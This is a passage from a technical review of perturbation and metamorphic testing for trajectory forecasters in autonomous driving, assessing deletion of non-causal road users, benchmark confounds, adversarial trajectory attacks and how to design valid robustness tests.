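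Removing all non-causal road users gave an average Abs(Δ) of 0.131 m across the six forecasters, and removing the causal ones gave 0.145 m. The first deletion removes far more road users, so the similar averages don't show that the forecasters treat the two groups alike. When equal numbers were removed, the change for non-causal road users was only 0.051 m, about a third of the change for causal ones. Part of this difference may come from distance, because causal road users are closer to the car. Removing non-causal road users at similar distances would be a stricter control.

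The overlap measure gave similar results, with the smallest changes under RemoveNoncausalEqual. For Wayformer, the distance between the closest pair of old and new paths was only 0.014 m after removing non-causal road users and 0.016 m after removing causal ones, so Wayformer may be stable here mainly because it responds little to other road users in general. Five of the six paths could also change without affecting this distance.

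### More data and dropping road users in training

More training data made the predictions more stable. For the version of MultiPath++ that predicts all road users, Abs(Δ) fell from 0.448 m with 10% of the training data to 0.226 m with all of it. As a share of the original error, it fell from 37% to 25%.

Roelofs and colleagues also deleted road users at random during training, each with a probability of 10%. When they applied this to all road users that the forecaster did not have to predict, Abs(Δ) fell from 0.226 m to 0.209 m, but the error on the original scenes rose from 0.900 m to 0.948 m. Deleting only stationary ones worked better, lowering Abs(Δ) to 0.183 m and the error on the original scenes to 0.819 m.

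Another experiment added about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training data and dropped only non-causal road users. The relative change fell from 38% to 37%, a small improvement for so much labelling. Accuracy on the original scenes also improved slightly.

### From a changed prediction to a fault in the forecaster

The reasoning behind the test is that the deleted road users did not influence the driver, so the driver would have taken the same path without them. A forecaster that had learnt what drivers respond to would therefore make the same prediction after the deletion. If the prediction changes, it must be relying on something else, such as an accidental pattern in its training data.

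Some of the failures fit this account well, and they are errors regardless of the labels. In one altered scene, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that forecasters infer where the road is from the traffic on it instead of from the map. In another case, they trained MultiPath++ long after its accuracy on new scenes had begun to fall. When the other traffic was removed, it predicted that the car would slow down needlessly, which an earlier version of the same network had not done.

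For smaller changes, the argument depends more on its premises, because a road user can be informative without influencing the target. Suppose a fallen branch blocks two lanes, and a car in the lane next to the target brakes for it. The target's driver sees the branch and would brake anyway, so a labeller could reasonably mark the neighbouring car as non-causal. But the forecaster's input doesn't contain the branch, and the neighbouring car's braking is the best evidence of it, so a good forecaster should change its prediction when that car is removed.

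Such evidence can also be misleading. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that follows another to a junction and then turns left. A forecaster that expects the two to keep moving alike will miss the turn. The paper's model, CRiTIC, estimates which road users affect which others and suppresses information from the rest. The paper reports that this improves robustness to the deletion of non-causal road users by up to 54%, without a significant loss of accuracy.

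However, CRiTIC's definition of a cause differs slightly from the labellers'. It uses Granger causality, a statistical definition under which one road user causes another's motion if the two users' pasts together predict the second one's future better than the second one's past alone. The car that brakes for the branch would therefore count as a cause, although a human labeller might leave it out.

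### Indirect influence and empty roads

Roelofs and colleagues did not require labellers to follow chains of influence. If the recording car is behind a queue of five cars, the labellers need to mark only the one directly in front of it. The car at the front of the queue can then be removed as non-causal, even though its braking would eventually slow the whole queue.

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection and a second one, that people judge road users one at a time but the test removes them in groups. If two pedestrians block a car's path, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still in the way, but removing both lets the car drive on.

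One study measured the effects of removing people from a scene by simulating pedestrians who avoid one another. A simulator can rerun the same scene without a particular person, so it gives the true effect of each removal. The target pedestrian often changed path when more than two individually non-causal neighbours were removed together.

In the same simulation, they trained six forecasters and compared the predicted effect of removing one person with the true effect. The mean error was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal people, 0.33 to 0.72 for people with a direct influence and 0.35 to 0.72 for people with an indirect one. The forecasters were fairly accurate when a single irrelevant person was removed, and their main error was underestimating real influence. This is evidence against the conclusion of *CausalAgents*, but it isn't very strong, because simulated pedestrians follow simple fixed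 rules and the scenes contained at most 18 of them. Identifying who has an influence is also harder for someone labelling real street scenes than for the simulator.

The altered roads may also be unnaturally empty. Deleting all non-causal road users removes about 87% of the traffic in an average scene. A forecaster may have been trained on few roads like that and could fail for this reason alone. Roelofs and colleagues list this as a possible explanation and found that predictions changed more when they deleted a larger share of the traffic. This finding doesn't establish that emptiness is the cause, because a larger deletion also removes more of the accidental cues on which a forecaster may rely.

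The training experiments don't settle the question either. Dropping each eligible road user with 10% probability leaves most of the traffic in place, so the forecaster still trains on few nearly empty roads. A better control would compare errors on the emptied roads with errors in recorded scenes that had few road users to begin with.

### BackgroundAgents

A more recent test, BackgroundAgents, builds on the same labels. It is one of three benchmarks in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) that divide Waymo scenes into "seen" and "unseen" groups. The other two sort scenes by safety risk and by road layout. BackgroundAgents counts the non-causal road users in each scene, puts the 15% of scenes with the most of them into the unseen group, and masks those road users in the unseen scenes. The seen scenes keep all their traffic, and the forecasters train only on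 them.

Averaged over five models, minFDE was 21.08% higher on the unseen scenes than on the seen ones, and minADE was 23.76% higher. These figures can't be read as the effect of masking, because the two groups also differ in how crowded the original scenes were:

| | All traffic kept | Non-causal road users masked |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with fewer non-causal road users | "Seen" result | Not in the benchmark |
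| The 15% of scenes with the most | Not in the benchmark | "Unseen" result |

The comparison is between diagonally opposite cells of the table. Testing the forecasters on the same crowded scenes without masking would fill the bottom-left cell, and comparing the two cells in the bottom row would then show the effect of masking alone.

Results for NAIVE, one of the five models, already show that the choice of scenes matters, because masking other road users cannot affect its predictions. NAIVE is a small reference network that receives only the target's own history.

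| Model | minFDE₆, seen (m) | minFDE₆, unseen (m) | Rise (m) | Rise in minFDE₆ | Rise in minADE₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIVE | 11.364 | 12.758 | 1.394 | 12.26% | 6.45% |
| AutoBot | 2.625 | 3.344 | 0.719 | 27.40% | 30.22% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.427 | 5.452 | 1.025 | 23.15% | 35.10% |
| Wayformer | 2.426 | 2.944 | 0.518 | 21.34% | 22.67% |
| MTR | 3.237 | 3.925 | 0.688 | 21.27% | 24.33% |

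NAIVE's final error rose by 12%, which must come from the choice of scenes. In metres, this was the largest rise of any model. The other four had larger percentage rises, 23.3% on average for minFDE. Subtracting NAIVE's 12% from this would not isolate the effect of masking, because NAIVE starts from a much larger error and crowded places may be harder in different ways for a forecaster that uses the map.

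Navarro and colleagues checked that the number of relevant road users per scene is similar in both groups. That rules out one difference, but crowded places may still have larger junctions or less regular driving. Masking also removes the distracting road users from the input, so the unseen scenes test forecasters on emptied roads, although the paper describes them as a test of how forecasters perform with many distracting road users.

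The collision rate, the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path, fell by 22% on average. Navarro and colleagues relate the drop to collisions with the remaining road users. The drop may not mean the predictions are safer. If the masked road users no longer count, a prediction can pass through the place where one of them stood without registering a collision. Scoring each prediction against everyone in the original recording would remove this effect.

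### Super Agents and Confounders

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, April 2026), a study from Freiburg and Bosch, repeated the deletion test on two other forecasters, MTR and EDA. The table shows the mean absolute change in minADE as a percentage of the original error. "With filter" means the forecaster has an added network layer that limits how much information about surrounding road users reaches the prediction.

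| Forecaster | Non-causal road users deleted | Causal road users deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| MTR with filter | 11.6% | 58.1% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |
| EDA with filter | 14.8% | 65.6% |

Deleting the few causal road users changed the error four to five times as much as deleting all the others. In *CausalAgents*, the two deletions had almost the same effect. MTR and EDA seem to rely much more on the causal road users, even though they were trained on only a fifth of the Waymo training data. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to better forecaster design, but the result is evidence against treating 25 to 38% as typical of forecasters.

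With the filter, predictions changed less when either causal or non-causal road users were deleted. This is the intended effect for non-causal road users, but it is not clearly an improvement for causal ones, because the prediction often should change when they disappear.

Jost and colleagues also tested two nuScenes forecasters, QEANet and LAformer, by adding random noise to the input trajectories. At a noise level of 0.2, the mean absolute change in minADE₁₀ was 0.75% for QEANet and 1.06% for LAformer. At 0.4, it was 1.48% and 2.06%. With the filter, LAformer's changes fell to 0.35% and 0.71% at the two noise levels, but its error on the original scenes rose from 0.948 m to 0.985 m.

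These changes are surprisingly small. If the higher noise level shifts every position by about 0.4 m, the speed calculated from two consecutive nuScenes positions would typically be wrong by 1.1 m/s. The effect may be small because the forecasters received speed separately, or because the noise affected only the surrounding vehicles. The test description doesn't specify which histories received noise.

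The study's main analysis uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each road user helps or harms a prediction. The software adds road users to the scene one by one and records how the error changes each time. A road user's Shapley value is the average change in error when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose the forecaster's error is 10 without other road users, 8 with only car A, 11 with only car B and 10 with both. Adding A lowers the error by 2 if A comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so A's value is the average, −1.5. B's value is +1.5. The two values cancel out, and removing both cars would leave the error unchanged. Jost and colleagues call road users like A "Super Agents" and those like B "Confounding Agents". They measure error as the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecaster gave the recorded future a higher probability.

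The next table gives minADE in metres for three sets of surrounding road users. For the nuScenes models, minADE is calculated with five paths. BeTop predicts two interacting road users together.

| Forecaster | All | Only Super Agents | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
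| BeTop, Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing the harmful road users improved QEANet's predictions almost as much as including any road users at all did, but it made hardly any difference for MTR and EDA. The finding that many surrounding road users make predictions worse therefore matters much more for some forecasters than for others.

Even the larger gains are probably overestimates. Jost and colleagues chose the Super Agents using the recorded future, which a system on the road would not have. The group therefore includes road users who helped only by chance in that scene.

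Five copies of QEANet, each trained from a different random starting point, disagreed about which road users were helpful almost as much as random guesses would. For MTR, causal road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the prediction, and non-causal ones matched the random baseline.

The second result may be less worrying than it sounds, because this comparison counts only whether a road user's effect is positive or negative. If a parked car barely affects a forecast, its effect could have either sign. Some of the effects were substantial, though. Non-causal road users that were harmful in all five copies of MTR had an average effect of more than 4 on the negative log-likelihood.

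### Using deletion to measure interaction

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) uses similar changes, but to find recorded scenes in which road users influence one another, because most driving data contain little interaction. It alters or removes the recording car's history and measures how much the predictions for other road users change. It treats a large change as a sign of interaction, not as a fault in the forecaster.

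They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of predictions into the other. One version compares predictions made without the car's history to predictions made with that history replaced by short, typical manoeuvres, such as turns or lane changes.

To check the results, five people each compared 1,000 pairs of nuScenes scenes and chose the more interactive scene in each pair. A model trained on their choices then ranked all the validation scenes. With the main forecaster, the ranking from removed histories had a correlation of 0.808 with this model's ranking, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.827 when both sides of the comparison used typical manoeuvres. Simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle or the number of vehicles within 5 m, had correlations below 0.3.

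So the forecaster's responses provide more information about who interacts with whom than distance alone does. The agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the model trained on human choices is built like a motion forecaster and could share some of the forecaster's biases. The result also concerns only the ranking of whole scenes, so it doesn't show that the forecaster identifies the right road user within a scene.

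*CausalAgents* treats human labels as correct and attributes disagreements to forecaster error, whereas Ding and colleagues use the forecaster to find interactions. They attribute most of their false alarms to unstable predictions, the weakness that *CausalAgents* was designed to measure. Repeating the deletion with several separately trained forecasters could help distinguish responses caused by this instability from those caused by real influence or useful evidence. If all the forecasters respond strongly when the same road user is removed, the response is more likely to reflect influence or evidence than a quirk of one training run, although forecasters trained on the same data can still share a mistake.

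## When an altered scene is a valid test

Errors usually rise on altered scenes, but a rise is evidence of a weakness only if the test suits the claim. Four conditions determine how much a result can support:

- **Unfamiliar input.** The altered scene is unlike the training data of the forecaster under test.
- **Known answer.** The tester knows which prediction would be correct, or at least how the prediction should change.
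- **One ability.** The change affects one thing the forecaster does, such as using the order of states, and leaves the rest alone.
- **Possible scene.** The scene, or the fault that the change imitates, could occur on the road.

| Perturbation | Unfamiliar input | Known answer | One ability | Possible scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevertEGO | Often, but not for parked or steadily moving cars | No | No, the last state changes as well as the order | No known fault does this |
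| ScrambleEGO | Yes, for cars moving at normal speed | No | Only with the current state fixed | No |
| Blackout | Depends on the gaps in training | Yes, the recorded future | No, it mixes lost and false information | Yes, as a brief outage, but less so with unflagged zeros |
| LaneDeletion | Usually | Yes, the recorded future | No, some forecasters also lose traffic information | Missing lanes are possible, a random scatter is unlikely |
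| Bent roads | Usually | Partly, the path should follow the road | Only if the speed stays the same | Yes, for some bends |
| Deleting irrelevant road users | Only if empty roads are rare in training | Yes, if the labels are right: the prediction should not change | Mostly | Yes |

Testers can check whether the input is unfamiliar before they run the forecaster. For each altered history, they find the most similar history in the training data and measure how far apart the two are. They then do the same for unaltered test scenes and compare the distances. For example, after re-centring and turning, the reversed braking car is a car that accelerates at 2 m/s², so it probably has many close matches.

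### Whether the recorded future is still correct

The recorded future followed from the original history, so it may not be physically plausible after an altered one. In the reversed, re-centred version, the braking car reaches the origin at 14 m/s and is speeding up, but in the recorded future it covers only 4.75 m in the next half second. That would require braking at 18 m/s², almost twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide. A sensible forecaster would continue the reversed motion and predict 32 m of travel in 2 seconds. This is 16 m from the recorded endpoint, so a large error here does not mean the forecast is poor.

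Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), who study deliberately misleading driving, object to tests that change only the past because the recorded future "no longer has any connection to the perturbed past". The objection applies to the largest five-path increase that Distelzweig and colleagues measured, in which RevertEGO raised PGP's minADE₅ from 1.28 m to 8.23 m. We can't tell from these figures how much of the rise comes from PGP predicting sensible continuations of a false history.

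LaneDeletion and missing data only remove information from the forecaster's input, so the recorded future remains a fair answer. It is still one draw from the distribution of futures that fit the information left, as long as testers choose what to remove without using the recorded future, which rules out deleting a route because the car later took it.

No known fault reverses recorded histories, so a forecaster should not treat a plausible history as a reversed one. If such a fault did occasionally occur, the same reasoning would apply to reversal, and the best forecaster would learn to recognise a reversed history and undo the change. The correct answer depends on whether the altered input represents a different motion or a faulty record of the same motion, and a test description should state which.

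Even when the recorded future is a fair answer, the altered scene justifies more uncertainty. Suppose the braking car's two newest states are missing and flagged as missing. The car was last seen at −11 m, moving at 12 m/s, one second before the moment of prediction. If the driver might hold any constant acceleration between −4 and +2 m/s², the car could be 7 to 34 m ahead two seconds after the moment of prediction. With the complete history, the same assumption gives 12 to 24 m.

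The range has grown from 12 m to 27 m, so a good forecaster should spread its paths to match. Five paths cover the wider range less densely, so minADE₅ will tend to rise even for the best possible forecaster. Negative log-likelihood is a better measure here because a forecaster scores best on average when it widens its prediction by the right amount.

### Detection tests and artefacts

A detection test doesn't need a correct future for each scene, because the only label is "original" or "altered". The test measures whether a warning signal is higher in the altered scenes.

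Distelzweig and colleagues use an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as the signal. They fit a smooth probability distribution to the endpoints that each member predicts and calculate its entropy *H*, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. For *M* members with distributions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average distribution $\bar p$,

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

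The result is zero if all members predict the same distribution. With three members, it reaches its maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10, when their distributions don't overlap, and moving the predictions further apart doesn't increase it further.

For the ensemble of LaPred, PGP and LAformer, the median epistemic uncertainty was above the upper quartile of the original scenes in every altered version except Blackout. An alarm set at that quartile would catch more than half of the scenes in each of those versions, but would also go off in a quarter of the original scenes. Under Blackout, the median was above the original median but not the upper quartile.

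Even a very high detection rate could have an uninteresting cause. Perturbations leave artefacts, such as impossible jumps, and a detector can pass the test by responding to these alone. A simple plausibility filter shows how easy the task is:

```
IMPLAUSIBLE(positions, dt)
    for each step between neighbouring positions
        v = length of step / dt
        θ = direction of step (unchanged if the length is 0)
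        if θ is more than 90° from the previous heading
            v = −v; θ = θ + 180°        (the car is reversing)
    for each pair of neighbouring steps
        a = change in v / dt
        κ = change in θ / (|v| · dt)
        if |a| > 10 or (|v| > 1 and |κ| > 0.2)
            return true
    return false
```

The limit of 10 m/s² is roughly the hardest braking possible on a dry road. Curvature, κ, is 1 divided by the turning radius, so the limit of 0.2 per metre means a minimum radius of 5 m. Schumann and colleagues use the same curvature limit and a similar rule for reversing cars. They set their acceleration limits at the extremes of their dataset, but consider these limits too loose because the data include several collisions. They suggest using a quantile instead, such as the value that 99.9% of recorded accelerations stay below.

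The filter rejects the braking car with the shuffled history, which would require an acceleration of at least 123 m/s². It also rejects histories with unflagged zeros in the two newest slots, because the false stop implies braking at 44 m/s². The reversed and re-centred car passes. Any history under LaneDeletion also passes, although a similar rule that counts lanes with dead ends would reject most of those scenes.

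Testers should run such a filter on the same scenes as the ensemble. They can compare the two by the probability that a randomly chosen altered scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen original one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. If the ensemble does no better than the filter, the test doesn't show that the ensemble's uncertainty reflects anything beyond the artefacts. Results on the altered scenes that the filter misses are more informative. For example, a car moving at 0.5 m/s passes the filter with its five positions in any order, because no shuffle implies an acceleration above 7 m/s².

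An uncertainty score used as an alarm should also be higher in scenes with larger errors. For the mixed ensemble, the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and minADE₅ was 0.28 on the original scenes, 0.26 under LaneDeletion and 0.17 under Blackout, where uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in error. The correlation rose to 0.32 under RevertEGO and 0.41 under ScrambleEGO, but those errors are measured against a recorded future that may no longer be the right answer.

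### What implausible scenes are good for

Engineers often test software with input that no user would supply. Reversing a history can serve as a unit test, which checks one small part of a program. If the prediction for a braking car doesn't change at all when its history is reversed, a programming error may be keeping the history from reaching the network. In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and check that the system notices it and switches to a safe fallback. Unflagged zeros suit this kind of test because a software bug could produce them.

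Implausible scenes can also be used to test an alarm. If an alarm doesn't go off when a car jumps back and forth at 48 m/s, it is unlikely to detect subtler problems.

Scenes with physically impossible motion may be a poor test of robustness. Schumann and colleagues argue that errors on such motion are probably due in large part to the input itself, and that simple filters could catch this input in a real car. If the car's software rejects a motion history before it reaches the forecaster, the forecaster's error on that history does not affect safety.

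Rankings based on such scenes are also unstable. Reversing the order of the states (RevertEGO) raised minADE₅ by 6.95 m for PGP and 2.01 m for LaPred, which makes LaPred look more robust. Shuffling the same states (ScrambleEGO) raised it by 0.76 m for PGP and 2.41 m for LaPred, so PGP looks more robust instead.

| Use | What a failure supports | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The code may not use this input as intended | The input affects the prediction in some way |
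| Fault injection | The system mishandles this fault | The system handles this fault at the tested severity |
| Alarm check | The alarm misses an obvious abnormality | The alarm detects this abnormality or its artefacts |
| Robustness on the road | Little, because a large error may be correct | Little, because the forecaster may be ignoring its input |

Implausible scenes are therefore useful for finding bugs but poor for ranking forecasters.

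### Expected relations instead of one correct path

Testers who don't know the correct path may still know how two predictions should relate. They can then use metamorphic testing, a software engineering method. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as checking relations between several runs of a program instead of comparing each result with a known answer. Testers run the program on a source input and on a follow-up input made from it. If the outputs break the expected relation, at least one is probably wrong, even if testers can't tell which.

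*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) uses two patterns for the paths of robots. Some changes should leave the path as it is, such as adding an irrelevant object away from it. Others should change the path predictably, such as moving the object that the robot has to reach. Both patterns have equivalents in motion forecasting:

| Change to the scene | Expected relation |
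|---|---|
| Mirror the map and all road users | The new paths are mirror images of the old ones |
| Delete a road user who has no influence | The paths stay the same, as *CausalAgents* assumes |
| Increase the speed throughout the history on a straight, empty road | The paths get longer |
| Remove and flag the newest states | The paths spread out more, on average |

In *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to pedestrians filmed by drones. They mirror or rescale the scene and check whether the predictions change to match. They alter a simplified map of surface types instead of the image, because mirroring the image would also mirror details such as the word "SLOW" painted on the street.

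Their forecaster, YNet, draws 20 random paths per run, so its output varies even when the scene stays the same. The test allows for this variation:

1. Run the forecaster eight times on the original scene and measure the distance between each pair of results. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which here matches each path in one set with a path in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible.
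2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances.
3. Mirror the scene and run the forecaster once.
4. Mirror the eight original results and measure the distance *D* from each of them to the new result.
5. Calculate *z* = (*D* − μ)/σ for each, and count a violation if a difference this large would occur by chance at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the original runs differ by 0.50 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and the mirrored run differs by 0.62 m. Then *z* is 2.4, which counts as a violation, although 12 cm may not matter to a planner. A more consistent forecaster breaks the rule with a smaller difference, and a forecaster with no random variation has a σ of zero. Setting a minimum distance in metres in advance would avoid both problems.

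Spieker and colleagues point out that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A forecaster that predicts everyone will stand still passes the mirror test, so testers still need to measure accuracy on the original scenes.

Mirroring a scene is an unusually good way to test forecasts of car motion. A mirrored Boston street has traffic on the left, as in Britain, so the scene could occur, but it is probably unfamiliar to a forecaster trained only in the United States. The recorded future, once mirrored, is a reasonable answer to score the forecast against, assuming that drivers behave the same with left and right exchanged. The test is milder for a forecaster trained on all of nuScenes, which includes data from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

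An expected relation can itself be wrong or incomplete. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations for self-driving systems from traffic rules, and three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) tests perception shared between vehicles. In its object-deletion test, the system should no longer detect the deleted object, and its correct detections of everything else should stay the same. A relation for a forecaster should likewise cover both what changes and what stays the same.

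### Giving an altered history a feasible future

Testers can also change the future along with the history. Schumann and colleagues do this by altering the driver's actions instead of the car's positions. Their purpose is to find misleading motion that a real car could perform, and they proceed as follows:

1. They calculate the acceleration *a* and the curvature κ at every time step of the recorded history and future.
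2. They change these values by at most 2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre, and keep the results within their overall limits for acceleration and curvature.
3. They recalculate the car's motion from the new actions. At each step of length Δ*t*, the speed *v* and heading θ become

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t,$$

and the car moves a distance of $v_{t+1}\Delta t$ in the new direction.

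4. They run the forecaster on the new history and adjust the actions to increase its error. A penalty keeps the altered motion within 0.9 m of the original, which leaves a car 1.7 m wide inside a lane 3.5 m wide. For the future, this limit applies only to the sideways distance from the original path.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 100 times.

A tester who wants a typical change instead of the most harmful one could skip the adjustment in step 4 and draw the changes at random.

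The braking car shows how the history limits the future. Suppose it brakes at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² from the start of its history. At the moment of prediction, it is 0.8 m further ahead than in the recording and drives at 10.8 m/s. To reach the recorded position of 16 m two seconds later, it has to brake at 3.2 m/s², which is firm but feasible. This is 1.2 m/s² more than in the recording, which is within the limit.

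Schumann and colleagues tested the forecaster Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, using 1.2 seconds of history to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The table shows the attacks designed to maximize average error.

| What the attack changed | Average error (m) | Average acceleration or braking in the history (m/s²) | Largest shift of the history (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0 |
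| Past positions | 4.045 | 53.4 | 0.77 |
| Past positions, with limits based on data statistics | 3.073 | 49.4 | 0.71 |
| Past actions | 1.030 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| Past and future actions | 0.250 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The attacks on positions caused the largest errors but required accelerations averaging about five times that of gravity. Small shifts in position can produce accelerations this large when the sampling rate is high. If positions are 0.1 s apart, moving one of them 20 cm along the path changes the calculated acceleration by 40 m/s². At the half-second intervals of nuScenes, the same shift changes it by only 1.6 m/s².

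Altering the future as well as the history reduced the error from 1.030 m to 0.250 m. The history also moved much less in this version, so the drop isn't due only to a fairer target for the prediction. The published error formula still measures the distance to the original future. The altered future can run ahead of or behind the original, so the distance to the altered future would be a better measure.

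A feasible future can still be unlikely. In another version, the attack steered the car into the oncoming vehicle while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. About 72% of the altered futures led to a collision, compared with 2% of the predicted paths. But the largest shift in the history averaged only 7 cm across the scenes, so the collision came almost entirely from what the driver did after the moment of prediction. No forecaster could reliably predict the collision from that history, so failing to predict it is weak evidence of a fault.

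### Severity levels, repeats and retraining

Running a perturbation at several strengths shows whether the error grows with the size of the change. In *STEP*, a platform for testing forecasters, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) applied the method that alters past and future actions, with limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. The table gives minADE₆ in metres for three forecasters trained on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts. *STEP* could not generate attacks against FJMP, so that row gives FJMP's error under attacks designed for ADAPT.

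| Forecaster | Attack designed for | Unaltered | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | ADAPT | 1.735 | 1.821 | 1.991 | 2.319 |
| AutoBot | AutoBot | 1.646 | 14.477 | 14.474 | 14.494 |
| FJMP | ADAPT | 2.022 | 12.598 | 12.579 | 12.519 |

ADAPT's error rises gradually, while AutoBot's jumps to over 14 m at the lowest level and then hardly changes. AutoBot's error is also almost the same under attacks designed for other forecasters. The study treats this as a security risk, because an attacker would not need access to the car's own model. The error may instead come from something common to all the altered scenes, such as the smoothing that is part of the perturbation. The study suggests that smoothing may explain why some attacks lowered ADAPT's error.

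A control with zero severity would help show whether the processing causes AutoBot's error. Testers run the scene through every processing step but leave the motion unchanged. If the error is still about 14 m, the processing is the cause. *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility* (2026), on models of access by public transport, uses 50 sets that each contain reference, modified and control scenes. It also describes its pass thresholds as conventions, not physical constants. Any pass threshold for a forecaster is also a convention, so testers should set it before they see the results.

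Repeating the random draws, as suggested for shuffling, doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *STEP* trained each of four forecasters nine times on different splits of Argoverse 2. AutoBot's scores varied widely and Wayformer's only a little, so a comparison based on one training run of each could be misleading.

Calculations of statistical uncertainty should treat each recording as one unit, because counting overlapping examples from the same recording as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

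Retraining the forecaster on altered scenes helps separate error caused by lost information from error caused by unfamiliar input. Under Blackout, PGP's minADE₅ rose from 1.28 m to 3.48 m. If a copy trained on scenes with the same alteration had an error of 1.78 m on them, 0.50 m of the rise would reflect information that the copy couldn't recover, and the other 1.70 m would arise because PGP wasn't trained on such input. The split is approximate because the copy may not have learnt everything it could.

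### A worked test specification

This example uses a map that ends too soon to test the suspicion that dead ends make PGP predict false stops. The car on route A–B–C travels 48 m in 6 seconds, so if the map ended after 30 m and PGP predicted a stop there, the final error would be 18 m.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | When the map ends early, PGP predicts false stops near the end of the map. |
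| Rule | Before PGP prepares its input, delete all lanes beyond a set distance ahead of the target and shorten lanes that cross the line. Leave all histories unchanged. |
| Severity levels | The map ends 60, 45, 30 or 15 m ahead. |
| Scenes | Use all nuScenes test scenes in which the target's current speed would take it past the end of the map within 6 seconds. |
| Repeats | Train five copies of PGP and run each one several times per scene, because its paths are partly random. |
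| Main measure | Calculate the share of predicted paths that stop within 5 m of the end of the map, minus the share that stop in the same area when the map is complete. |
| Other measures | Report minADE₅, the error at each half second, and the distance between the old and new paths. |
| Threshold | At 30 m, a rise of 10 percentage points or more in the main measure counts as a failure. |

The rule for choosing scenes uses the current speed because the forecaster also receives it. Choosing scenes by how far the car really drove would favour forecasters that always predict long paths.

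Four controls rule out other explanations:

- **A cut at 80 m.** PGP's map ends there anyway, so the prediction should change no more than it does between repeated runs. A larger change points to a processing error.
- **A complete map without the road users beyond the line.** Shortening the map also hides these road users from PGP, and this control measures that effect separately.
- **A copy of PGP retrained on shortened maps.** Its error shows how much of the loss is avoidable.
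- **A forecaster that uses only the target's history.** Its predictions and scores should stay exactly the same.

The test meets the four conditions fairly well. The fault could occur, the recorded future is still a fair answer, and the controls separate the effect of the map from that of traffic. The remaining condition, that the input is unfamiliar, still needs checking because some training scenes may contain roads that end close to the car.

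If the rise passes the threshold in all five copies and the controls show no other cause, we can conclude that PGP, trained on nuScenes, predicts false stops when its map ends 30 m ahead. If the rise stays below the threshold, the test found no problem of that size at that distance. Neither result supports a claim about misplaced lanes, other forecasters or map errors in general.

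## Comparison with differences found in real recordings

Altered scenes can help engineers choose a forecaster only if the forecaster that performs best on them also performs best in unfamiliar traffic. Unfamiliar traffic usually comes from a natural shift, a difference between training and test data that arose in the real world, such as a new city, a snowy winter or another set of sensors. A direct test would rank the same forecasters on altered scenes and on natural shifts, then compare the two rankings. None of the driving studies discussed above or below makes this comparison, although one of those below contains enough results for a rough check.

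### Evidence from image classifiers

Image classification researchers have studied the question for longer. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, and others were natural, such as newly collected photographs. Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers measured robustness by how far a model's accuracy exceeded what its standard test score would predict. Robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones.

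Later work partly disagreed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that training on artificially changed images helped with some natural shifts (e.g. in image style) but not others (e.g. in geographic location). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on ordinary test data closely predicts accuracy under many shifts, but less closely under some synthetic ones.

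These results may not carry over to driving. The object in a noisy photograph is still recognisable, so the correct label stays the same, but reversing the history, as RevertEGO does, can make the recorded future the wrong answer. Transfer could therefore be even weaker for RevertEGO than for noisy images. It could be stronger for missing lanes or missing states, which resemble faults in real cars. Comparisons in both fields need to account for ordinary accuracy.

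### Holding out recorded scenes

Held-out splits, which reserve one kind of scene for testing, leave the recordings unaltered, so the recorded future really did follow the history.

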